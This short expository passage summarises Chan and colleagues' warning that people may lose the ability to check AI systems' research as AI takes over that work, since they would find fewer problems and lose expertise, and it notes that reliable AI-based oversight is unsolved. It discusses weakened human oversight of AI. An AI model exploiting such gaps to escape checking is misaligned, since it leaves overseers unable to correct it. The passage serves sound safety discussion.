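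Chan and colleagues warn that people could lose the ability to check a system's work as AI takes over research, since they would have fewer opportunities to find problems and less of the expertise needed to recognize them. Learning to judge AI research takes years, and people now get much of that training by doing the work that AI is taking over. Chan and colleagues also describe using AI reliably for oversight as an unsolved problem.
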